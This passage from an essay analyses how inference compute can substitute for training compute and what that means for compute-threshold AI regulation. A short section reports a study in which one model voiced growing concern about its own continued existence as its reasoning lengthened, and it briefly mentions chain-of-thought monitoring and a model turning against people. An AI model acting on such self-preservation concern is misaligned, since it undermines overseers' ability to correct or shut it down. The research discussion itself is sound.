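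Some people expected pre-training to continue as before. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, predicted the week after o1's release that GPT-5 would "dwarf GPT-4 in both size and capabilities", and that OpenAI would then apply o1's method to models of that size. The models released in 2025 would help show who was right. Until then, the reports gave companies and investors a reason to see inference compute as a replacement for larger training runs, though it could also be used alongside them.

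### The first policy reactions

Ball (2024), in *An Extraordinary Alien*, argued that o1 had undermined the basis of most existing and proposed AI regulation. Lawmakers had assumed that developers could make a model much more capable only by making it bigger, and that training compute determined what it could do. He thought o1 had disproved the first assumption and complicated the second, since a model's danger would now also depend on how much compute people used to run it.

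Ball suspected that neither o1-preview nor o1-mini had reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the US executive order and California's Senate Bill 1047, or even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He was most struck by o1-mini, which seemed small enough that something similar might soon run on a personal computer, yet did better on the AIME than GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's largest Llama model. He thought a later model of this kind might have dangerous coding abilities yet fall below every proposed threshold. After Governor Newsom vetoed the California bill, Ball wrote in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it had been becoming outdated before it could become law.

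He was guessing how much compute was used, because OpenAI had not published the amounts. The guess is reasonable for the 10²⁶ threshold, which no company had officially reported exceeding by July 2024. It is less convincing for the EU threshold, which Heim and Koessler thought GPT-4 had probably exceeded. If OpenAI built o1-preview from a model trained with about as much compute as GPT-4, the EU's rules would have covered o1-preview too.

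o1-mini is better evidence, because it suggests that, at least on competition mathematics, a model with less training compute could overtake models with more. But o1-mini was worse than GPT-4o at many ordinary tasks, and its lead in mathematics depended on a method that other developers had not yet copied. Ball himself expected the large companies to apply the method to their biggest models, which could put those models back in front. He also expected a Chinese company to produce a similar model within months, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

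The other problem would remain even if the largest models regained their lead. Ball predicted that researchers around the world would learn to draw new capabilities out of existing models. A model could then become more dangerous after its developer had tested and released it. Anyone can download an open model's parameters and train it further with RL, and users of a closed model can still pay for more tokens or more attempts.

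OpenAI's own results included an example of how large this gap could be. The company trained o1 further in programming and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for high-school students. Under the contest's rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model was the same both times, so a tester who had seen only the first result would have called it an average contestant.

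The higher score depended on the contest's grader, which picked out the correct programs from thousands of wrong ones. Someone looking for a software flaw has a similar check, because they can run an attack to see whether it works. Someone trying to make a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory for each check, so thousands of untested suggestions would be of little use. The gap between a model's tested ability and what a well-funded user can get from it is therefore likely to be wider for hacking than for biology.

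Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that o1 thought for seconds but that the company wanted later versions to think for hours, days or even weeks. He named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a result that would justify a high inference cost. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge has since produced such a proof working with Anthropic's Claude.

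Longer reasoning also had some safety benefits. On one set of difficult prompts, which included attempts to trick the model into helping with something harmful, GPT-4o responded safely 71% of the time and o1-preview 93% of the time. OpenAI also hoped to monitor chains of thought for signs that a model was manipulating its user. But it showed users only a summary of each chain, so outside researchers could not do the same monitoring.

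Ball opposed regulating inference because governments would have to monitor everyone's use of language models, or make developers and cloud companies do it. He thought this would violate people's privacy and lead them to hide much of their use. He preferred to regulate what people do with AI and to make society better able to withstand misuse. His objection is strong against a limit on how much inference compute each user may buy, but it does not apply to a rule that developers must test their models with large inference budgets before release, because that would require no information about users. OpenAI had already tested o1 for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, under its own Preparedness Framework, regardless of whether any law's compute threshold applied.

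## How much training compute can inference compute replace?

A training-compute threshold fails as a filter if a model below it can match one above it by using more inference compute. Whether this is possible depends on an exchange rate, which is how much more inference compute a model needs to match one trained with ten times as much compute. Researchers have estimated this rate since 2021, first for a board game and later for language models.

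Researchers usually express the rate at which inference compute replaces training compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If a hundred times more inference compute replaces ten times more training compute, the rate is two orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, or 2 for short. The lower the rate, the better inference compute substitutes for training compute.

The rate compares multiples of compute, not amounts of FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter example model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and uses about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on a 50-million-token task. Multiplying its training compute by ten adds about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while multiplying its inference compute by fifteen adds only about 10²⁰ FLOP per task. If both had the same effect on performance, the bigger training run would save compute only for someone with more than half a million such tasks. A company with millions of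 customers may well have that many, but a criminal who wants to break into one network would use far less compute by scaling inference.

### A board game

The earliest estimate comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Each network learned by playing against itself, using a method called AlphaZero. Before each move, the program uses the network to search possible continuations, so a larger search uses more inference compute.

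All the networks used a search of 64 positions during training. Jones then tested them on a nine-by-nine board with searches of between 1 and 512 positions. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with a search about fifteen times smaller, a rate of 1.18 orders of magnitude of search per order of magnitude of training compute.

Jones had expected inference compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute, so he was surprised that the factors were so similar. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

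The trade had limits even in this simple game. A search can't be smaller than one position, and each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, flattening at the top. At Jones's rate, searching 512 positions instead of 1 is worth about 200 times more training compute. Hex also suits this kind of search unusually well, because its rules are exact and every game has a clear winner.

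### Language models before o1

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made the most widely cited estimates in Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023). They fitted curves to published results for several techniques, including search in Hex and repeated attempts at programming problems. Their estimates varied with the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
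|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1 to 2 orders of magnitude | about 1 |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | 2 to 3 | about 2 |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many cheap attempts | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 |

The estimate for most language tasks excludes tasks that depend on specific facts or narrow skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. More inference compute usually can't supply a fact that the model didn't learn in training.

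Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings in training compute only in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check every answer. Their programming data came from AlphaCode, which generates many candidate programs for each problem. When AlphaCode could submit only ten candidates, extra samples eventually stopped helping because it could not always pick out the correct ones. In that case, 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced about one order of magnitude of training compute. With unlimited submissions, their fitted curve suggested that six orders of magnitude of inference compute could replace four of training compute when accuracy was close to perfect.

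They had little confidence in that last figure, because they had extended the curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping, even with no limit on their number. They thought few economically important tasks could be checked so easily, but they named chip design and hacking as possible exceptions, and the hacking exception matters a lot to a government worried about cyberattacks.

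Villalobos and Atkinson also plotted training compute against inference compute, with lines joining the combinations that gave equal performance. Many of these lines are roughly L-shaped. Near the corner, a developer can use more of one kind of compute and less of the other, but along either arm, adding more of one saves almost none of the other. They called the usable part near the corner the span, and counted a trade as usable if saving one order of magnitude of one kind took fewer than six extra orders of magnitude of the other.

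They expected most single techniques to have a span of one or two orders of magnitude. Combining techniques might extend it to only two or three, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. They did not expect spans of more than three or four unless someone found a new kind of technique. A later essay, Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, also describes the span as limited, often to a few orders of magnitude.

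These estimates do not include a curve for chain of thought because Villalobos and Atkinson could not find enough data to fit one in 2023. The gap is important because OpenAI built o1 around this technique a year later.

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared the two kinds of compute more directly. They gave a small language model extra inference compute on mathematics problems and compared it with a model about fourteen times larger, with total compute held equal. The small model could do better on problems it already solved some of the time. More pre-training worked better on the hardest problems, where the small model almost never succeeded and repeated attempts would be expected to help little.

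### The tenfold gain from reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the Algorithmic Improvement from Reasoning Models* (2025) estimated how much more pre-training an ordinary model would have needed to score as well as the reasoning model o1, a quantity it calls the compute-equivalent gain. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then found the point on the curve that matched o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, that point was at about nine times GPT-4o's training compute.

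Epoch AI found similar gains on two sets of mathematics problems. It estimated that the improvement from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was equivalent to using about 10 times as much training compute, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. A developer could therefore get the benefit of a tenfold larger training run while barely increasing the training compute that a threshold measures.

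The tenfold gain combines the effects of extra RL and longer answers, so it can't be used as an exchange rate between training and inference compute. The two effects can be roughly separated in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. Epoch AI found that the extra RL and the extended thinking contributed about equally, which would make each worth roughly a threefold increase in training compute. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so replacing each order of magnitude of training compute would take 2 to 2.6 orders of magnitude more tokens, a much worse rate than Jones found for Hex.

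For this calculation, Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. It also ignored other improvements in training methods and had few models to fit the curves to. The result is good evidence that reasoning models brought a large gain on some benchmarks, but weak evidence of how much of that gain came from inference compute.

### Ruiloba Portilla's analysis

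The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, has proposed an international agreement to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026), written during a MIRI fellowship, examines whether inference compute could undermine such a limit.

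He matched test results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each of four benchmarks, he sorted the results into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He also did this separately for models with different amounts of training compute and for models released in different half-years.

Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, and the combinations of training compute and tokens that gave similar scores formed rough L shapes like those Villalobos and Atkinson had drawn. In every release period, the gains from extra tokens shrank, and scores eventually levelled off or fell. Later models scored higher for the same number of tokens and, on most of the benchmarks, could use more tokens before reaching their best score. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that training-compute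 thresholds are still useful, but that regulators should allow for a possible jump in capability from inference compute.

He bases his exchange rate on GPQA Diamond, where models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. His token counts therefore imply that inference compute is a better substitute for training compute than he says, and almost exactly as good as Jones found for Hex.

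The close match with Hex is probably a coincidence, because the figure is so uncertain. Each of his bands of training compute was half an order of magnitude wide. Two models in bands that start a factor of ten apart can therefore differ in training compute by a factor of about 3 to 30, so the rate could be between about 0.8 and 2.3. He also points out that the training compute of most closed models is an estimate.

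He also counted tokens instead of FLOP. If a developer follows Hoffmann and colleagues and uses ten times as much training compute to increase parameters and data by the same factor, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many parameters and needs proportionally more compute per token. The smaller model would then use 14 times as many tokens as the larger one but only about 4.5 times as much compute. Many developers no longer scale models this way, so the correction may be smaller, but it would again make inference compute look like a better substitute.

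The plateaus are harder to interpret than the exchange rate. Most of the comparisons are between different models, not between small and large budgets for the same model. If the models that use the most tokens are weaker, the average will fall at high token counts even if every one of them would improve with more tokens. Some plateaus may also reflect the test, since no model can score above 100%. Diminishing returns need not end in a plateau, since a rising straight line on a logarithmic axis also has them.

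The budgets were small by the standards of agent runs. Ruiloba Portilla's data give the token total for a whole benchmark, so 1.6 million tokens for GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about 8,000 per question, or fewer if the testers asked each question several times. A plateau at that level is weak evidence of how an agent would perform with 50 million tokens for one task. On hacking tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), success rose steadily with the compute allowed for each task.

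Ruiloba Portilla also did not study repeated sampling with a check on the answers, the method that gave Villalobos and Atkinson their largest savings. His benchmarks lean towards science and other questions with easily checked answers, because those have the most public results.

### Do larger models make better use of tokens?

One of Ruiloba Portilla's comparisons avoids many of these problems. It compares gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. OpenAI used about nine times more compute to train the larger one. Both models have several reasoning effort settings, which affect how many tokens they use. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark, but how much each model gained from extra effort varied widely by benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as steeply with extra tokens as the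 smaller model's. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more.

The larger model tended to have the steeper curve on harder benchmarks. Each slope is based on only two effort settings, so a small error in either score could change it considerably. But the pattern is consistent with Snell and colleagues' finding that their small model gained most on problems it could already solve some of the time.

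Ruiloba Portilla's comparison suggests that inference compute replaces training compute least effectively on hard, long tasks, although he infers the opposite. If larger models gain more from each extra token on hard tasks, a smaller model falls further behind when both get a bigger token budget. That would be good news for compute thresholds, because the models trained with the most compute would remain the most capable on the tasks that matter most.

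He also says that models with more training compute need fewer tokens to reach a given score. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found otherwise within one family of models, testing several sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of controlled difficulty. Larger models could solve harder problems, although the gains shrank as the models grew. But answers grew longer as problems got harder in much the same way for every size, so the larger models were no more efficient.

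Both results can be true. Ruiloba Portilla measured the tokens needed to reach a score on a whole benchmark, which a model can reach with fewer tokens by solving more of the questions. Eliassi-Rad looked at how the length of answers changed as difficulty rose. DeepSeek also trained all the models in this family on the output of R1, so they may have learned to write answers of similar length. It seems fairly safe to say that larger models solve more problems, but it is less clear that they need fewer tokens to solve the same problem.

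Even if a larger model scores higher at every inference budget, a smaller model might still catch up if its user chooses a bigger budget.

### Can a 10²⁴ model match a 10²⁷ model?

In the essay Forethought published in February 2025, Toby Ord gave the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that, with 10,000 times more inference compute, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The first model's training compute is a tenth of the EU threshold, and the second's is 100 times the threshold. Ord repeated the example that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

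For the example to work, four orders of magnitude of inference compute have to replace three of training compute, a rate of 1.33. Ord's February essay suggested a rule of thumb that comes close to this:

- effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

With 24 orders of magnitude of pre-training and 4 extra orders of inference, the result is 24 + 2.8 = 26.8, which corresponds to about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The other published rates give the following results for the same model with the same 10,000-fold increase:

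| Basis of the rate | Rate | Equivalent training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 1.18 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | 1 to 2 | 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, programming with ten submissions | 1.45 | 5.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 1.4 | 7.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Epoch AI, rough estimate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 to 2.6 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |

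Most of these results are close to 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much lower, but it would still be above the EU threshold. Ord's factor of 10,000 is therefore a plausible exchange rate.

Ruiloba Portilla thought his results slightly undermined Ord's example, but his rate does not undermine it. At 1.4, replacing three orders of magnitude of training compute takes about 16,000 times more inference compute, and at 1.16 it takes about 3,000 times more. His plateaus are the real objection, because every figure in the table assumes that the rate stays the same while inference compute grows 10,000-fold, and most of the measurements cover a much shorter range. Jones varied the size of the search by a factor of 512, Ruiloba Portilla's rate comes from a factor of 14, and AlphaCode's useful range with ten submissions was a factor of about 28. Only the curve for unlimited programming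 attempts goes beyond 10,000, and Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated part of it.

Ord acknowledged that many methods plateau no matter how much inference compute they use, and that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. But he thought AI companies were quickly finding ways to delay these plateaus. As evidence, he cited o3, which had used about 10,000 times as much compute on ARC-AGI as o1-mini without its performance levelling off.

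This is weaker evidence than it looks, because o3 and o1-mini are different models. The rise from o1-mini's score to o3's reflects better training as well as more inference, while Ord's example assumes the model doesn't change. The best comparison within a single model is between o3's two settings, which differed in compute by a factor of 172. METR (2026) sees some reason to think that new models typically reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any expense. If so, spending more on inference can't give an older model everything a better model can do.

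The disagreement is therefore about how far the gains continue, which probably depends on the task. For tasks that rely on facts the model never learned, the gains may stop almost at once. For tasks with a quick and reliable check, such as finding a working exploit for a piece of software, four orders of magnitude is within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson thought possible. Ord expected the earliest threat to come from someone using a very large multiple of the usual inference compute on a few important tasks, and falling prices make that more affordable.

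Ord also did not think his example meant governments should give up compute thresholds. He expected the most capable models to keep relying on large amounts of compute. But a model can be dangerous without being the most capable. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can reach the ability that worried lawmakers when they set a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, that ability is still a concern even if other models are more capable.

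### When more thinking does not help

On some tasks, extra reasoning has little or no effect. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts across its collection of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. Reasoning models were little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Epoch AI suggested that such tasks are harder to check, and so harder to train for. It also warned that benchmarks contain an unusually large share of tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate how widely reasoning helps.

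Longer reasoning can make answers worse, an effect researchers call inverse scaling because performance falls as compute rises. Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, and models could become distracted and answer less accurately as they reasoned for longer.

Inverse scaling does little to limit someone who wants to misuse a model, because they can ask for shorter reasoning or run many short attempts instead of one long one. Gema and colleagues chose their tasks to expose the problem, so the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. They do show that a tester shouldn't assume the longest reasoning gives the best score.

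*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* also tested models on safety questions at different reasoning lengths. Most behaved much the same however long they reasoned, but one expressed more concern about its own continued existence as its reasoning got longer, including distress at the prospect of no longer being able to help people. It's unclear whether such statements predict what a model would do, but a test with only short reasoning would not have revealed them. The paper concludes that a model may seem aligned when it reasons briefly and behave worse with more compute, so testers should try the full range of reasoning lengths.

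### Compute extrapolation

The plateau matters a great deal to Ord's example. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay Forethought published in November, Tillman (2026) proposed that where the plateau occurs depends partly on how long a model worked on each task during training.

Suppose a developer trains a reasoning model with RL and limits each attempt to 100,000 tokens. When people later use the model, it may well do better with a budget of 100,000 tokens than with 10,000, but it may or may not do better still with a million. Tillman uses the term "compute extrapolation" for cases where a model keeps improving beyond the amount of compute it used per task in training.

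A single enormous training task would distort this definition, because the model would have learned little from it. Tillman therefore sets a cut-off, N, so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used N FLOP or less. A method shows compute extrapolation if using it with more than N FLOP on a task still improves performance.

He describes the size of the effect with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves until it has used 20 times N and then levels off, its ceiling is 20. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with the gains that the earlier part of the curve would predict:

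- performance at compute C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

Here f is a curve fitted to the results below N. If a model gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute and scores 50% at N, it would score 70% at 100 times N if the trend continued. If it actually scores 60%, it has made half the predicted gain, so p is 0.5. A p of 0 means no compute extrapolation, and a p of 1 means the earlier trend continues unchanged.

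Tillman thinks that o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had almost no compute extrapolation. Their performance rose with longer reasoning only up to about the lengths used in training. This would be unsurprising, because RL can only reinforce behaviors that appear in the training attempts. A model that has never worked for a million tokens has had no practice at keeping track of that much work, or at deciding when to abandon an approach after hundreds of steps.

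The gains that o1 and o3 made from repeated sampling do not contradict this. Tillman is mainly concerned with methods the model learns in training, such as writing a longer chain of thought, whereas people apply majority voting from outside the model. o3's higher score on ARC-AGI came from more samples rather than longer ones, so it doesn't show what one much longer attempt would have achieved.

Tillman believes AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects it to be strongest where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and hacking. In other domains, a model may first need to get better at judging its own progress. He thinks better ways to manage long contexts and divide work among many agents will raise both the ceiling and the slope.

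His distinction offers another explanation for Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus. Models without compute extrapolation would level off near the length of their longest attempts in training, and the plateau would move to higher token counts as developers trained on longer tasks. Models with compute extrapolation would also level off later. Ruiloba Portilla's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because AI companies do not publish how much compute their models use per task in training.

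It also makes Ord's example easier to test. Suppose the 10²⁴ FLOP model normally answers in 1,000 tokens and had a maximum of 100,000 in training. Using 10,000 times more inference compute in a single attempt would take about 10 million tokens, which is 100 times the training maximum, so the model would need a ceiling of at least 100. If Tillman is right, early reasoning models had ceilings too low for this. He thinks many newer methods may have a ceiling between 1,000 and 1,000,000, or none at all.

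Tillman argues that compute extrapolation makes dangerous-capability evaluations much harder. If a model can't extrapolate, testers can get close to its best single-attempt performance by giving it as many tokens as it used in training. If it can, there is no obvious point at which to stop adding tokens. With a training maximum of 100,000 tokens, an extrapolation ceiling of 1,000 times that maximum would mean testing with 100 million tokens per attempt, the largest limit that McFadyen and colleagues used. A ceiling of 1,000,000 times would mean 100 billion.

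Testers could predict the results of larger budgets from smaller ones, but the curve may bend at N, and outside testers do not know where N is. A forecast based only on results below N would be too high for a model with a slope of 0.5, while a tester who assumed that gains stop at N would miss half of the predicted improvement. The developer knows how much compute the model used on each training task, so it could run a few tests well beyond that amount and measure the slope directly. It would need to do this separately for hacking and biology, since Tillman expects the slope to differ between domains.

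## 2025: is the extra inference spent by users or inside training?

A company can let customers use more inference compute when they run a finished model, or use more itself during training by having models generate attempts and text for the next model to learn from. Toby Ord called these inference-at-deployment and inference-during-training in the essay Forethought published in February 2025. Somebody pays for the extra compute on every task at deployment, whereas the company pays once for the extra compute in training, and the new model may cost no more to run than the old one.

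Ord analysed each case separately to make the consequences clear, though he expected companies to do both. His October 2025 revision, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more cautious. In February he wrote that rapid growth of inference at deployment would "derail" governance through training-compute thresholds, but in October he wrote only that it could "potentially undermine" such measures.

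### If users pay for it

After training a frontier model, a company can use the vast number of chips that training required to run copies of the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that there could be millions of copies. If the model needs 100 times more inference compute to reach a given ability, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, for example 10,000 instead of a million, so the model would have less immediate effect on the world. When Ord discussed this on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the interviewer added that a model that turned against people would also have too little compute to run many copies of itself.

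The first human-level systems would also cost more to run. In the same interview, Ord assumed that each step in the GPT series, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, took roughly 100 times more compute, so two more steps would take 10,000 times more. If a model that reached human level through pre-training cost $1 an hour to run, one that reached it through inference might cost $10,000. Companies would quickly give all kinds of jobs to the $1 model, but very few to the $10,000 one.

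This example assumes that replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training with inference means each task takes ten times as much compute. Ord's rule of thumb gives a similar figure, about 8.5 times. It implies about 27 times as much inference compute, but the larger pre-trained model would itself use about 3.2 times as much per token, and 27 divided by 3.2 is about 8.5.

Ord thought high costs could give researchers time to study human-level systems, and policymakers time to see them demonstrated, before the systems were cheap enough to transform society. The amount of time depends on how fast prices fall. The cost of reaching o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell more than 200,000-fold in 19 months, and a similar fall would bring $10,000 an hour down to less than five cents.

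High inference costs also make stolen models less valuable. Suppose a company spends $70 million on training a model and $700 million a year on running it for customers. A rival that steals the parameters and offers the same service saves the $70 million but must still pay the $700 million. Open models become less useful for the same reason, since anyone can download the parameters for free but still needs the chips to run them. Ord concluded that inference scaling would somewhat reduce both the benefits and the risks of open models.

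Ord's October revision added an exception to the discussion of stolen and open models, covering attackers who need only a few tasks done well. Someone seeking information on how to obtain a biological or chemical weapon might need answers to a handful of questions. Even if each answer costs $10,000, the total is tiny compared with the cost of training, so a stolen or open model saves the attacker almost the whole expense. Inference scaling also increases the number of models that are good enough for the purpose. This exception greatly weakens the reassurance that high running costs offer, because a single successful attack can do enormous harm.

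Access to AI would become less equal too. Ord wrote that people had grown used to everyone getting the same quality of AI for about a dollar a day. OpenAI then began charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference compute. A user can also spend 1,000 times the normal amount on one hard mathematics problem and nothing extra on easier ones, whereas a larger pre-trained model costs more to run on every task.

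Ord also expected the industry to change. AI companies have had high development costs and low costs per customer, which favours a few large firms. If each customer costs more to serve, smaller firms may find it easier to compete. Companies can also spread inference across many sites, whereas training works best in one place, so governments would find it harder to track frontier AI by watching the largest data centres.

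### If companies use it in training

Ord suspected that pre-training had slowed because developers lacked good text. The web still had about 30 times as much text as developers had used for GPT-4. Yet court documents showed that Meta had trained models on LibGen, a pirate library of copyrighted books, because the company could not reach GPT-4's level without those books.

A reasoning model can produce more high-quality text for pre-training the next model. It can write many proofs or programs, and the developer can test them and keep the best. Essays have no such test, but a model could write many of them, revise them several times and select the best. It could also sort through human writing and discard the worst. Ord thought this synthetic data would mainly let developers go back to scaling up pre-training.

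A repeated version of the idea might speed up progress much more. It's called iterated distillation and amplification, and it has three steps:

1. Amplification: the developer gives a model extra inference compute, so that it performs better than it normally would.
2. Distillation: the developer trains a new model to match that performance without the extra compute.
3. The developer gives the new model extra inference compute and repeats the process.

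DeepMind used this process in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Given a position, its neural network assigned each possible move a probability and estimated the chance of winning. The network began with random parameters, so its first outputs were useless. To amplify the network, the program ran it thousands of times before each move while searching through possible continuations. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then guided the search in the next 25,000 games.

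Within 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours, it could beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to zero. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds of amplification and distillation. Ord gives these Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
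| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

Distillation taught AlphaGo Zero's network to play at a professional level without any search, but search still added 2,130 Elo points. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so a 2,130-point lead means odds of about 200,000 to one. Someone who tested only the network would not have seen that, with search, it was far stronger than any person.

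Ord suggested that a developer could do the same starting from a language model such as GPT-4o. The developer would let the model reason at length, train a new model to give equally good answers directly, and repeat. Each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run. Ord said this was arguably a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities.

Nobody knows whether it would work this well for language models. Many questions in ordinary language have no reliable check, unlike a game of Go, which has a clear result. Ord also thought the gains might stop after a few rounds, or that each round might need a larger model. In October he added that no AI company was known to have used the method successfully on language models. DeepSeek had done one round of distillation when it trained smaller models on R1's output, but those models still write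 long chains of thought, so they still need extra inference compute each time someone uses them.

### Progress inside a company

If a company uses inference compute to train better models, it can improve its best model several times without releasing it. This compute counts towards the EU AI Act's threshold, but Ord pointed out that the threshold requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the EU market. Governments might not know that progress had sped up, and the public could not try the new models and get used to them. Ord therefore wanted companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

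Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each revealed that they had models more advanced than any they had released. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published the pre-training losses of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). His charts include unreleased models from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

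Outsiders learned of this gap only because Anthropic chose to publish the figures. But the figures are not evidence that Anthropic uses iterated distillation and amplification. The November model also had a much lower pre-training loss, so better pre-training may explain much of its lead.

### How much compute RL uses

At first, developers could improve models by scaling up RL without adding much to total training compute, because RL used so little of it. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for RL. Increasing the RL tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, and increasing it a hundredfold raises the total to 200. But once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100.

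xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, seems to have reached that point. According to reports that Ord cites, xAI used roughly as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord puts the post-training compute at about 10²⁶ FLOP. If the split really was even, Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the whole model would imply about 2.5 × 10²⁶ for each part. These numbers are rough, but either figure for RL alone is at least as high as the US executive order's threshold for a whole model.

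Ord thought Grok 4's performance had not improved much despite all this RL, and suggested that RL might be extremely inefficient for frontier models. A plausible reason is that RL with a pass-or-fail reward gives a model at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, whereas in pre-training the model can learn something from every token. Longer attempts therefore use more compute for each bit of feedback.

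A bit of information from RL may help a model more than a bit from pre-training, though, since learning that a long plan worked could be more useful than learning the next word of a web page. Grok 4 is also only one model, and Ord called the evidence inconclusive.

A comparison of OpenAI's models suggests that RL can bring large gains. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to RL. But o3 also writes much longer answers than GPT-4o, so RL alone may not explain the difference. Even if RL is inefficient per FLOP, it can be the best option for a company that lacks the time or data for a larger pre-training run.

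### Where the gains came from

Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up around April 2024. The best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after that date as in the two years before. Epoch links the change to reasoning models and the growing use of RL. But o1 did not come out until September 2024, so if the April date is right, something else must have contributed at first.

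In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the effect of RL from that of longer reasoning. Like Epoch AI, he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but he also allowed for the length of their answers. Even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote about twice as many tokens as the older one, so part of the gain that Epoch AI attributed to RL could have come from longer answers.

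Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and used it to estimate how well the model would do if it wrote only as much as the older one. He attributed any improvement at equal length to RL, and the rest to longer reasoning:

| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
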